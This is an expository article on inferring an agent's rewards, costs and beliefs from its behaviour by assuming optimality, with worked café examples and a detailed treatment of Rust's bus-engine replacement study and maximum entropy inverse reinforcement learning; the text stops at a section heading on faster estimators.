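# Inferring an Agent's Task Parameters from Its Behaviour by Assuming Optimality

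## How actions can reveal the problem an agent is solving

Inferring an agent's task parameters means using its actions to estimate the numbers that define the problem it is solving. These numbers describe how much the agent values each outcome, how strongly it avoids effort, and how it assumes the world works. The agent can be a person, an animal or a trained machine. An observer who sees only the actions cannot measure these numbers directly, so the observer assumes that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so, for some problem in a specified family (a model class). The observer then looks for the problem in that family whose solution best matches the recorded behaviour.

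Several fields arrived at this idea separately. Control engineers have had a version of it since 1964, economists since the 1980s and computer scientists since 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the economists and computer scientists ended up with nearly the same equations. An economist may use them to forecast how people will respond to an untried tax, while a roboticist may use them to make a machine drive as people do without having to define good driving. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. Neuroscientists apply the same approach to animals. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives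 that organize animal behavior*, inferred the objectives that mice switch between while hunting crickets, and tested the result by predicting actions they had not used for fitting.

People seem to reason in a similar way before they can walk. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed infants an animated character that jumped a low barrier to reach one companion but refused a medium one. For another companion, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a tall one. The character then stood between the two companions on level ground and chose one. Infants looked longer, the usual sign of surprise in such studies, when it chose the companion for whom it had made the smaller effort. The same happened when ramps or gaps replaced the barriers. Across the three experiments, 80 infants looked for an average of 27.0 seconds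 at the surprising choice and 21.6 seconds at the other. The character had reached both companions equally often and only its effort had differed, so the infants could not have worked out its preference by counting visits.

Liu and colleagues describe the inference with two formulas. The agent chooses actions for their utility, U = R − C, reward minus cost. The observer then works backwards by Bayes' rule:

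P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | R, C) × P(R, C)

A guess about the agent's rewards R and costs C is more probable when it makes the observed action A more likely and when it was more plausible beforehand. The infants needed only to rank the two companions, but an observer who wants to infer amounts needs a fuller description of the agent's problem.

### The decision problem

The agent's task is usually described as a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state s, which includes everything that affects what can happen next. The agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities are the dynamics of the task. The reward function R(s, a) gives the agent's immediate gain from taking action a in state s, and a cost is a negative reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives a reward t steps ahead the weight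 γᵗ, so later rewards count for less.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The action value Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. For the best policy, the action values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation, averaged over the states the action may lead to. Q appears on both sides of the equation, so one way to solve it is to start with any guess for Q, evaluate the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. When γ is below 1, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single solution, though slowly when γ is close to 1.

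Suppose someone leaves the office for coffee, and each step subtracts c from the total reward. The near café is one step away and worth 1, and the far café is three steps away and worth r. The walk is short and certain to end, so γ can be 1. On the way to the far café, the recursion makes each position worth the value of the next one minus c. The trip is therefore worth r − c from one step away, r − 2c from two steps away, and r − 3c from the office. Going to the near café is worth 1 − c, so the best policy is to walk to the far café whenever r − 1 exceeds 2c.

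An agent that followed this policy to the letter would go to the same café every day, and real agents do not. This is awkward for the observer. If the policy leaves no room for chance, a single visit to the other café has probability zero, and no values of r and c can explain a record that contains visits to both. The common remedy is softmax choice:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

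Here τ is the temperature. When τ is close to 0, the agent almost always takes the best action, and when τ is very large, it picks at random. With two options, the formula simplifies so that the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the first over the second equals the first's action value minus the second's, divided by τ.

Economists and computer scientists justify the softmax formula differently. In the economists' account, each action carries an extra reward that the agent can see and the observer cannot, perhaps because it is raining or a colleague wants company. The agent always chooses the best action that day, but its choices look random to the observer. If these hidden rewards follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) with scale τ, the softmax formula follows exactly. Much of the work in computer science assumes instead that the agent receives a bonus of τ times its policy's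 entropy, a measure of randomness. Rawat and Rust show that both assumptions give the same choice probabilities. In both, the maximum in the Bellman equation is replaced by the smoother expression τ log Σ exp(Q/τ), because the agent plans for its own future variability. A third account treats choices of lower-value actions as errors. Observers can seldom tell from the data which account is right, but the answer affects whether an occasional trip to the less attractive café was the right choice that day, because of a hidden reward, or an error that left the agent slightly worse off.

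### From a record of choices to an estimate

Collect everything that is unknown about the agent's problem into one list of task parameters, θ. In the café case θ contains r and c. The likelihood of θ is the probability of the recorded actions if θ were true. Because it is a product of many numbers below 1, people work with its logarithm:

ℓ(θ) = Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

Maximum likelihood chooses the θ that maximizes ℓ. In the inner loop, the observer solves the Bellman equation for a trial θ, converts the action values to choice probabilities with the softmax formula, and sums the log probabilities of the recorded actions. In the outer loop, the observer adjusts θ to increase this sum and repeats the inner loop. If θ also includes the dynamics, the observer can add the log probabilities of the recorded state changes to the sum.

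The inner loop takes most of the computation. An observer who describes the state by d continuous quantities and divides each into N bins must handle Nᵈ states again for every trial θ. Much of the technical literature is about avoiding this, for instance by approximating Q with a neural network. The outer loop can miss the best θ, because the likelihood may have several peaks and an uphill search stops at the first one it reaches. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise starting the search from many random points and keeping the best result.

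### Hidden states, beliefs and honest mistakes

So far the agent could see the state. Often it cannot: an animal does not know whether there is food in a closed box. In a partially observed problem the agent receives an observation o, whose probability O(o | s, a) depends on the hidden state, and it has to act on a belief b, a probability distribution over the states it cannot see. After each action and observation a consistent agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

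b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum uses the dynamics to predict the next state from the old belief, and the factor in front reweights each possible next state by the probability of the new observation in that state. The Bellman equation still works when the belief replaces the state, and the agent then has action values Q(b, a).

The agent computes its belief using an internal model, which consists of its assumptions about how the world changes and what its senses detect. Because this model may be wrong, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, distinguish between rational and optimal agents. An agent is rational if its actions are the best according to its own internal model and rewards, and optimal if they are the best for the task as it actually is.

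The café example shows how an agent can be rational but not optimal. Suppose that the far café is open on half of all days, that a closed café is worth nothing, and that there is no time to turn back. The agent can see from the office whether the far café's light is on, which it is 80% of the time when the café is open and 30% of the time when it is closed. If the light is on, a well-informed agent raises its belief that the café is open from 0.5 to 0.73. With r = 2.4 and c = 0.35, the far trip is then worth about 0.70 and the near one 0.65, so the agent should go to the far café. Another agent wrongly thinks that the light is on half the time when the café is closed. Seeing the light raises its belief to only 0.62, so it values the far trip at 0.43 and rationally chooses the near café, even though the far one is the better choice.

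An observer who assumes that the agent knows the facts about the light will mistake the second agent for a well-informed one that values the far café at about 2.03 instead of 2.4. The observer has interpreted a mistaken belief as a preference. Anyone who infers rewards has to decide what the agent knew, and an error in that decision makes the estimates wrong without any visible sign.

### Inferring a reward and copying a policy

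Behaviour cloning predicts or reproduces behaviour without inferring rewards. It learns the policy directly, as a rule from states to actions, and does not assume that the actions are good. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the example of an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. Cloning learns to turn right at a particular junction, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function under which the demonstrated routes make sense.

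The difference between copying a driver's actions and inferring the driver's preferences matters when the surroundings change. A closed road can make a learned right turn useless, but the driver's dislike of delay and steep hills presumably remains. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics in which it was learned, whereas a reward can in principle carry over to new dynamics, but only if they are suitably related to the old ones.

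Economists make the same distinction between "reduced-form" models, which summarise behaviour, and structural ones. Rawat and Rust illustrate it with Danish cars. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data show almost nothing about what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what the same owners would do under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A summary of past behaviour could not have supported this forecast, but the forecast depends on the estimated preferences being the real ones.

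Some researchers want the parameters themselves, rather than a way to reproduce the behaviour. Daptardar and colleagues want to infer the internal model and preferences of an animal that may be making interesting mistakes, partly so that they know what to look for in its brain.

### What the different traditions take as known

The methods differ mainly in which parts of the problem the observer assumes in advance. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually assumes the dynamics are known and infers the reward function. The classical form also assumes that the agent sees the state.

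Economists likewise use structural estimation to infer rewards, and they usually estimate the dynamics from data. They assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs about the consequences of its actions match the true probabilities, so the observer can estimate those beliefs from recorded events. Economists often fix the discount factor in advance as well. These assumptions are optional. In some settings the reward is not seriously disputed, and economists can infer the agent's beliefs instead.

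The term "inverse optimal control" is confusing because researchers use it for two opposite problems. In control theory, it means inferring the cost that a controller minimises, and *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025) notes that early work took the system's dynamics as given. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) accordingly treats inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning as the same problem. But Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, use the term for the reverse case, where the observer knows the rewards and infers the agent's internal model of the dynamics.

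Inverse rational control, the approach of Wu and colleagues, treats both the agent's rewards and the dynamics it assumes as unknown. The agent knows the structure of the task (for example, that food comes and goes in the boxes) but may be wrong about the rates, and it has private costs and rewards. The observer infers the assumed rates and the rewards together, and also reconstructs what the agent believed at each moment. Daptardar and colleagues concede that inferring rewards and dynamics at once is in general an ill-posed problem. It becomes manageable only when the model class is narrow enough, so the inference depends heavily on the observer's choice of class.

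### Two cafés, worked in full

In this example, the agent can again see everything, and the observer has data on its choices. The near café is still one step away and worth 1. On one map the far café is 3 steps away, and the agent goes there 8 times in 10. On another map it is 5 steps away, and the agent goes there 5 times in 10. The observer assumes softmax choice with τ = 0.5 and wants to infer r and c.

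When the far café is d steps away, its action value exceeds that of the near café by

(r − dc) − (1 − c) = r − 1 − (d − 1)c

and the logarithm of the odds of going far is this difference divided by τ. On the 3-step map the odds are 8 to 2. The logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and multiplying by τ = 0.5 gives

r − 1 − 2c = 0.693

Choices on the 3-step map cannot separate the two unknowns, because they fit both an agent with r = 1.69 that loses nothing by walking and an agent with r = 3.69 that loses 1 per step. Ten thousand more choices on the same map would only make the estimate of 0.693 more precise.

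On the 5-step map the odds are even, the logarithm is 0, and

r − 1 − 4c = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2c = 0.693, so c ≈ 0.35 and r ≈ 2.39. These are the maximum likelihood estimates because they reproduce both observed frequencies exactly, and no choice probabilities can fit better. The café's attraction could be separated from the burden of the walk because only the distance changed. The infants in the barrier experiments were helped in the same way.

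The answer still depends on the observer's assumption that τ = 0.5. If τ is 1 instead, the right-hand side of the 3-step equation doubles to 1.386 and that of the 5-step equation stays at 0, so c doubles to 0.69 and r − 1 doubles from 1.39 to 2.77. Every choice probability stays the same, on these two maps and at any other distance, so an agent that cares twice as much and chooses twice as noisily behaves identically. Setting the near café's worth at 1 fixes a zero point but not the unit of measurement, because only the difference r − 1 enters the choice. Even unlimited data of this kind would not determine r, c and τ together, which is called a failure of identification. It is the mildest case of a general difficulty, that quite different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

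The ratio of c to r − 1 is one quarter whatever τ is, so we can still conclude that the far café's advantage offsets exactly four extra steps. Comparisons between agents are less reliable. If the same analysis gives a second person a c of 0.7, that person may dislike walking twice as much as the first, or may care about everything as much as the first does but choose more consistently.

### Would the method find the right answer?

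A parameter recovery check gives some idea of how far to trust an estimate of c ≈ 0.35 from 20 choices. The observer simulates an agent with known parameters, fits the simulated choices exactly as if they were real, and repeats this many times to see whether the estimates match the known values.

For the cafés, most of the answer can be worked out without a computer. With 10 choices on each map, the standard large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.25 for c and about 0.85 for r, which is poor. Simulation would also show that the estimates sometimes diverge, which is worse. An agent that goes to the far café with probability 0.8 will go there all ten times in about one run in nine. The likelihood then has no peak. It keeps rising slowly as r and c grow together, so the search increases both without limit. With 100 choices on each map, this practically never happens, and the standard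 errors fall to about 0.08 for c and 0.27 for r.

Wilson and Collins ran such a check on a simple learning model by simulating 1,000 learners, each making 1,000 choices between two slot machines. Their fits recovered the inverse temperature, 1/τ, well between about 1 and 10 and less well outside that range. Recovery is worse at the high end because learners there nearly always take the better option, so they behave alike whether 1/τ is 20 or 40. Wilson and Collins recommend running the check over the range of values that real data produce.

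They also call successful recovery a best-case scenario, because the simulated agent belongs to the model class by construction and a real agent may not. If no member of the class generated the behaviour, the model is misspecified and the fitted parameters describe an agent that does not exist. Daptardar and colleagues make the same reservation about their own method. Its best-fitting agent is always rational because the class contains only rational agents, so a fit alone cannot show that the animal was rational.

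### Does walking cost anything?

An observer can at least compare one class with another. Take a rival in which walking is free, c = 0, and only r is open. Distance then makes no difference, so the rival has to give the same probability on both maps. Its best choice is the overall frequency, 13 in 20 or 65%, which corresponds to r ≈ 1.31. The two maximised log-likelihoods are

walking costs c per step: 8 ln 0.8 + 2 ln 0.2 + 10 ln 0.5 = −11.94

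walking is free: 13 ln 0.65 + 7 ln 0.35 = −12.95

The recorded choices are e^1.01, or about 2.75, times as probable under the best walking-cost agent as under the best free-walking agent. This number is the likelihood ratio. It can't fall below 1, because the walking-cost class includes free walking as the special case c = 0 and so can never fit worse. To compare nested classes, statisticians use twice the difference in log-likelihood, which is 2.03 here. If walking were free, chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 15% of the time, according to a large-sample approximation that is rough for 20 choices. The value is below the conventional threshold of 3.84, which chance would exceed 5% of the time.

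Any extra parameter improves the fit a little, whether or not it stands for something real. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case, a "model" with one parameter per choice, which simply records what the person did. It fits perfectly and predicts nothing. Information criteria charge for parameters to offset this. With k free parameters and n choices, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

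AIC = 2k − 2ℓ

BIC = k ln n − 2ℓ

where ℓ is the maximised log-likelihood and a lower score is better. AIC charges 2 per parameter however much data there is. BIC charges ln n, which is 3.0 for 20 choices and 5.3 for 200. The table gives both, for the 20 choices above and for ten times as many in the same proportions.

| | Walking costs c per step | Walking is free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free parameters | 2 (r and c) | 1 (r) |
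| Log-likelihood, 20 choices | −11.94 | −12.95 |
| AIC, 20 choices | 27.87 | 27.90 |
| BIC, 20 choices | 29.86 | 28.89 |
| Log-likelihood, 200 choices | −119.35 | −129.49 |
| AIC, 200 choices | 242.71 | 260.98 |
| BIC, 200 choices | 249.31 | 264.28 |

With 20 choices, the two classes have nearly equal AIC, and BIC is lower for free walking by about 1. An observer using BIC would tentatively conclude that this agent does not mind walking, even though its visits to the far café fell from 8 in 10 to 5 in 10 when the walk grew longer. With 200 choices, BIC is lower for the walking-cost class by about 15. The agent's habits are the same in both cases, but twice the gap in log-likelihood grows tenfold, from 2.0 to 20.3, while BIC's penalty for the extra parameter rises only from 3.0 to 5.3.

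These scores rank only the classes in the table. The table leaves out, for example, an agent that doesn't mind walking but is impatient, with a discount factor γ below 1, so that coffee further away is worth less now. With γ ≈ 0.77 and r ≈ 2.87, this agent also goes to the far café 80% of the time at 3 steps and 50% at 5. Its class also has two free parameters, so its log-likelihood, AIC and BIC exactly equal those of the walking-cost class, however many choices we observe. A third map with the far café 7 steps away would distinguish the two classes, because the agent that dislikes walking should go there 20% of the time and the impatient one 31%.

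## Bus engine replacement: inferring a manager's costs

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance at the city bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he decided, for each bus, whether to keep the engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Replacing an engine too early wastes money, but waiting too long leads to repair bills and breakdowns with passengers on board. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used ten years of these decisions to infer the costs that would make them optimal. Economists still test new methods on this data, most recently in *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026).

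Zurcher supplied odometer readings and maintenance diaries for 162 buses, from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust fitted his model to 104 of them: 67 newer buses (his groups 1 to 3) and 37 from 1975 (group 4). These 104 buses give 8,156 monthly observations but only 60 engine replacements, so Zurcher did not replace the engine in more than 99% of the observations.

According to the records, Zurcher replaced engines sooner on the newer buses than on the 1975 ones, at about 200,000 miles on average instead of 257,000, even though a replacement cost more on the newer buses ($9,499 compared with $7,513).

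### The decision problem

The state x is the mileage since the last replacement, which Rust divided into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. The two actions are to keep the engine or to replace it, and their immediate rewards are

R(x, keep) = −c(x)

R(x, replace) = −RC − c(0)

Here RC is the cost of a replacement, and c(x) is the monthly cost of running an engine with mileage x, including maintenance, fuel, insurance and Zurcher's own estimate of the goodwill lost to breakdowns. Rust had no data on these costs, so he inferred c from Zurcher's decisions. Adding the same amount to every c(x) would not change any decision, so he set c(0) to zero and estimated only how costs grow with mileage. In the simplest version they grow linearly, c(x) = kx, which leaves two unknowns, k and RC.

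A 1975 bus that keeps its engine stays in the same mileage bin the next month with probability 0.39, moves up one bin with probability 0.60, and moves up two with probability 0.01. Replacing the engine resets the mileage to zero.

### Why no mileage threshold fits

If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be a threshold policy, which replaces every engine as soon as it passes some mileage y. But among the 1975 buses, Zurcher replaced one engine at 121,300 miles and another at 387,300, and five buses were still on their first engine after more than 310,000 miles. Whatever y is, some of these decisions have probability zero under a threshold policy.

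A common fix is to add a random error to the predicted action. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because Zurcher then always chooses the best action in the theory but randomly departs from it in the statistical model. Rust instead used hidden rewards, or shocks, ε(keep) and ε(replace), which Zurcher sees each month before he decides but which are missing from the records. A large negative ε(keep) might mean that a component has just failed, and a large negative ε(replace) might mean that every service bay is full.

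Zurcher therefore replaces the engine when

Q(x, replace) + ε(replace) > Q(x, keep) + ε(keep)

Rust gave the shocks independent Gumbel distributions, also called extreme-value distributions. The difference between two such shocks follows a logistic distribution, so the probability of replacement is

P(replace | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(Q(x, keep) − Q(x, replace)))

This is the softmax formula for two actions with τ = 1. Rust had to fix the scale, as in the café example.

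The shocks also change how Zurcher should plan. He does not know next month's shocks, but he knows that he will see them before he has to act. The value of arriving at mileage x is therefore the expected value of the better option once the shocks are known. For Gumbel shocks with mean zero this works out as

V(x) = log[exp Q(x, keep) + exp Q(x, replace)]

If both actions have Q = 5, the ordinary maximum is 5 but V is 5.69. The extra 0.69 is what Zurcher can expect to gain by waiting to see which action the shocks favour. Putting V into the Bellman equation gives the soft Bellman equation:

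Q(x, keep) = −c(x) + γ Σⱼ pⱼ V(x + j)

Q(x, replace) = −RC + γ Σⱼ pⱼ V(j)

where pⱼ is the probability that the bus moves up j bins in a month.

All this depends on an assumption that Rust called conditional independence. Given the mileage, each month's shocks are unrelated to last month's, and they do not affect how far the bus travels. Without this assumption, the shocks would be part of the state that Zurcher plans over, and the equation would be far harder to solve. Rust admitted that the assumption is strong, and he tested it by checking whether last month's decision helps to predict this month's, which it shouldn't if the assumption holds. He found no clear evidence that it did for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15), but he did find evidence for the newer ones (p = 0.004). He suspected that the cause was lasting differences between individual buses, which the model treats as identical.

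### The nested fixed point algorithm

Nobody can write down the likelihood of Zurcher's decisions as a formula in k and RC, because it depends on V, and V is only defined as the solution of an equation. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm computes it numerically, with an inner and an outer loop:

1. Estimate the mileage probabilities pⱼ by counting how often buses moved up zero, one or two bins.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for trial values of k and RC (the inner loop). The solution is the "fixed point" of the name.
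3. Adjust k and RC to raise the log-likelihood of Zurcher's decisions and repeat step 2, until no change raises it (the outer loop).
4. Starting from these estimates, maximise the likelihood of decisions and mileage together, so that the standard errors allow for uncertainty in the pⱼ.

Rust used a monthly discount factor of 0.9999. At that value, repeatedly applying the Bellman equation may remove only a ten-thousandth of the error per pass, so shrinking the error tenfold would take about 23,000 passes. He instead used a version of Newton's method, which needed two iterations. On an IBM PC this took about a minute, and evaluating the likelihood once on 16,000 bus-months of data took about four minutes. Newton's method also supplies the derivatives that determine which way the outer loop moves.

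Other economists later removed the inner loop by treating the values V(x) as extra unknowns and the Bellman equation as a constraint on them. Rawat and Rust report that the two approaches run at roughly the same speed once both use Newton's method.

### What the decisions implied about costs

The table gives Rust's estimates for straight-line costs, with standard errors after the ± sign, including estimates for a myopic manager, who ignores the future (γ = 0). The dollar figures come from setting the estimated RC equal to the actual price of a replacement, which supplies the missing unit.

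| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly observations | 3,864 | 4,292 |
| Forward-looking: RC | 11.73 ± 2.60 | 10.08 ± 1.58 |
| Forward-looking: k | 0.0048 ± 0.0018 | 0.0023 ± 0.0006 |
| Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles | $3.91 | $1.71 |
| Log-likelihood | −2,708.37 | −3,304.16 |
| Myopic: RC | 8.30 ± 1.04 | 7.64 ± 0.72 |
| Myopic: k | 0.110 ± 0.026 | 0.072 ± 0.014 |
| Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles | $126 | $70 |
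| Log-likelihood | −2,710.75 | −3,306.03 |

(Rust's text gives $3.75 and $1.70 for the forward-looking manager. The figures in the table follow from his printed estimates.)

The forward-looking estimates suggest that Zurcher replaced the more expensive engines sooner because he thought their running costs rose more than twice as fast. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks in the paper. Rust tested whether one set of parameters could fit all the buses and got a likelihood ratio statistic of 85.5, which overwhelmingly rejects a single set, but most of that comes from the newer buses covering more miles per month. If we compare only the log-likelihoods of the replacement decisions, the statistic is 8.6, and a larger value would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time if the parameters were the same for all the buses.

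The estimates also show how much each decision depended on factors Rust could not observe. His fitted curve for the 1975 buses levels off at a replacement probability of about 7% a month at 450,000 miles. At that mileage, a new engine costs $7,513 and saves about $154 in the first month. The softmax formula implies that the savings in later months are worth about $5,400, so in a typical month replacement still costs about $1,900 more than it saves. The hidden shocks make up this difference in 7 months out of 100. The difference between the two shocks has a standard deviation of about $1,350, which is far larger than the $1.71 that each 5,000 miles adds to monthly costs.

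### Was Zurcher looking ahead?

A myopic manager replaces an engine only when this month's saving justifies the full price of replacement, so he would replace engines only if running costs rose steeply with mileage. The myopic estimates imply that a newer bus at 300,000 miles costs about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine, while the forward-looking estimates imply about $235.

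The forward-looking model also fits better. The likelihood ratio statistic is 4.76 for the newer buses (p = 0.029) and 3.75 for the 1975 buses (p = 0.053). For all the buses pooled it is 12.78 (p = 0.0004), and Rust concluded that the data clearly reject myopia. I would put less weight on the pooled figure, because pooling imposes the same costs on buses that seem to differ. Adding the two separate statistics gives 8.51 with two degrees of freedom, or p ≈ 0.014.

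In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2023) re-estimated the model and found that the original program mistakenly rounded mileages up to the next bin instead of down, which misrecorded the month after each replacement. With this error corrected, the three statistics are 4.76, 3.79 and 12.94, so the conclusion does not change.

The assumed shape of the cost function matters much more. Rust fitted several shapes to the pooled buses, each with a forward-looking and a myopic manager. These log-likelihoods cover the replacement decisions only:

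| Shape of c(x) | Forward-looking | Myopic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperbolic, k/(91 − x) | −305.61 | −325.70 |
| Straight line | −300.25 | −306.64 |
| Square root | −299.31 | −302.70 |
| Quadratic | −297.94 | −299.33 |
| Cubic | −296.52 | −296.41 |
| Any shape at all | −261.64 | −261.64 |

The forward-looking manager's advantage in fit shrinks as the shape of c becomes more flexible, and disappears with a cubic. When c can take any shape, the two managers must fit equally well, because for any pattern of replacements we can choose the cost at each mileage so that a myopic manager produces exactly that pattern. The impatient coffee drinker and the one who disliked walking were indistinguishable for a similar reason.

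Zurcher's decisions are therefore evidence of foresight only if we also assume that costs rise in a fairly simple way. Rust acknowledged this in a footnote and relied on outside knowledge, since it is not believable that a bus's running costs rise by thousands of dollars a month. He also could not estimate γ precisely. Changing it from 0.9999 to 0.98 hardly affected the fit, because a lower γ postpones replacement in much the same way as a higher RC.

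Rust could not determine the shape of the cost function from the manager's decisions. Twice the gap in log-likelihood between the straight line and the unrestricted shape is 77. Chance alone would produce about 89 on average, because the straight line imposes about 89 restrictions. None of the shapes failed this test. They differ mainly above 300,000 miles, where Rust had few observations. The quadratic makes replacement less likely after 350,000 miles, and the cubic makes it much more likely after 300,000.

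So Rust showed Zurcher the fitted curves and asked him about them. Zurcher picked the ones from the straight-line and square-root models, which level off at 7 or 8% a month. He explained that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. A mechanic who keeps an old engine replaces its parts as they fail, so after 400,000 miles much of the engine is fairly new. Asking the agent provides useful evidence that is unavailable in studies of mice, though people don't always describe their own habits accurately.

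The choice between the forward-looking and myopic models affects forecasts. Rust computed how many engines the company would replace at other prices. At the price the company paid, both models predict the same number of replacements because they fit the same records. At lower prices the myopic model predicts many more replacements than the forward-looking model, and at higher prices many fewer. Prices had hardly changed during the ten years, so Rust could not tell from past purchases which forecast was right.

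### A shortcut in two steps

The nested algorithm solves the decision problem again for every trial value of the parameters. In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid this, which Rawat and Rust describe in current notation. It starts from the softmax formula turned round:

log[P(replace | x) / P(keep | x)] = Q(x, replace) − Q(x, keep)

The left-hand side is something an observer can estimate directly, by counting how often Zurcher replaced engines at each mileage. These frequencies are an estimate π̂ of his policy, and if we know the policy we don't need to search for the best one. We only need the value of following it:

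V(x) = Σₐ π̂(a | x) [R(x, a) − log π̂(a | x) + γ Σₓ′ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′)]

The term −log π̂ is the average hidden shock in the months when Zurcher chose action a. If he replaces engines at some mileage only 7% of the time, he does so when the shock strongly favours replacement, and the average shock in those months is −log 0.07 ≈ 2.66.

The equation contains no maximum, so it is an ordinary system of linear equations. With straight-line costs it also splits into parts:

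V(x) = −k M(x) − RC N(x) + E(x)

M(x) is the total discounted mileage, in bins, on which Zurcher can expect to pay running costs, N(x) is the discounted number of replacements, and E(x) is the discounted sum of the hidden shocks. None of the three depends on k or RC, so the observer can compute them once, in the first step, and then try many values of k and RC in the second step with simple arithmetic.

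Errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into M, N and E, and from there into the costs, so the cost estimates are noisier than those the nested algorithm would get from the same decisions. In the bus data, a bin at high mileage may contain only one bus, which makes the estimated probability of replacement 0 or 1, depending on whether that bus's engine was replaced. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so the observer has to smooth the frequencies before using them.

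Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira found a remedy in 2002. Their method uses the estimated costs to compute a better policy, replaces π̂ with it, and estimates the costs again. Rawat and Rust note that if these rounds converge, the final estimates are as precise as the nested algorithm's and usually take less time to compute.

### The same formula from maximum entropy

The computer scientist Brian Ziebart and his colleagues derived the softmax formula without assuming hidden shocks. They began with features, which are measurable quantities that a reward might depend on. Zurcher's problem has two features: minus the engine's mileage when he keeps it, and −1 when he replaces it. The observed feature counts are the sums of each feature over the record, with later months discounted.

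Many policies would produce the same counts on average. Ziebart and colleagues chose the most random of them, on the principle that an observer should not assume more structure than the data require. Their method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, solves

maximise E[−Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ)] = observed feature counts

where f is the list of features. The word "causal" means that only the randomness of the agent's choices counts. An earlier version from 2008 also counted randomness in the world, which made the inferred agent look too fond of risk.

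The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier θ to each constraint. Rawat and Rust show that the solution is a softmax policy whose action values satisfy the soft Bellman equation, with reward R(s, a) = θ · f(s, a). The multipliers are the reward weights, which for Zurcher are k and RC. His policy is the same one Rust had derived from Gumbel shocks.

The search for θ is easy to interpret. Under softmax choice with τ = 1, the log probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). If we add these up along a long record, discounting as we go, the values of the states in between cancel on average. What remains is the total reward collected minus the value of the starting state. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is then

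∇ℓ(θ) = observed feature counts − feature counts predicted under θ

Ignoring discounting, suppose the current θ predicts 70 replacements and Zurcher made 60. The replacement feature is −1 for each replacement, so the gradient for RC is −60 − (−70) = 10. The observer raises RC, and the model then predicts fewer replacements. When every predicted count matches the observed one, the gradient is zero and the likelihood is at its maximum.

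Each round of the algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation, computes how often the resulting policy visits each state, and adjusts θ by the difference in counts. This again nests an inner solution inside an outer search over θ. Ziebart and colleagues applied the 2008 version to Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in held-out data.

### Hidden information or randomised choice

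Rust and Ziebart thus arrive at the same formula but explain it differently. In Rust's model Zurcher never randomises, whereas an agent with an entropy bonus does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) treats the two models as a single mathematical object, and they cannot be told apart from a record of states and actions.

Rawat and Rust find the entropy bonus hard to justify for people. It is unclear why Zurcher would care how random his policy is, rather than what it costs. The bonus is useful when training a robot because it keeps the robot trying different actions. Economists have also derived softmax choice from the cost of gathering information, but only for a single decision. Extending the derivation to a sequence of decisions would require a model of how the agent learns.

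More detailed records could help distinguish the two explanations. If Rust had known each month which components had failed and which service bays were free, Zurcher's decisions should have been easier to predict under the hidden-information explanation, but not if Zurcher was simply randomising. The failed independence test for the newer buses fits hidden information slightly better, because facts about a bus can persist from month to month, unlike a fresh randomisation. But the test is also evidence against the exact form of both models.

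A third reading, that the agent makes mistakes, can lead to different predictions. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, applies the softmax formula to action values from the ordinary Bellman equation. Its agent plans as if it will always choose the best action in future, even though it sometimes chooses a worse one. In Rust's model, the value of each action includes the benefit Zurcher expects from next month's shocks. The two models can therefore assign different probabilities to the same decision even when the rewards and τ are the same.

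### Faster and larger estimators

Zurcher's problem has 90 states and two unknown costs. Researchers have recently aimed at problems with millions of states, or with rewards too complicated to write as a short formula.

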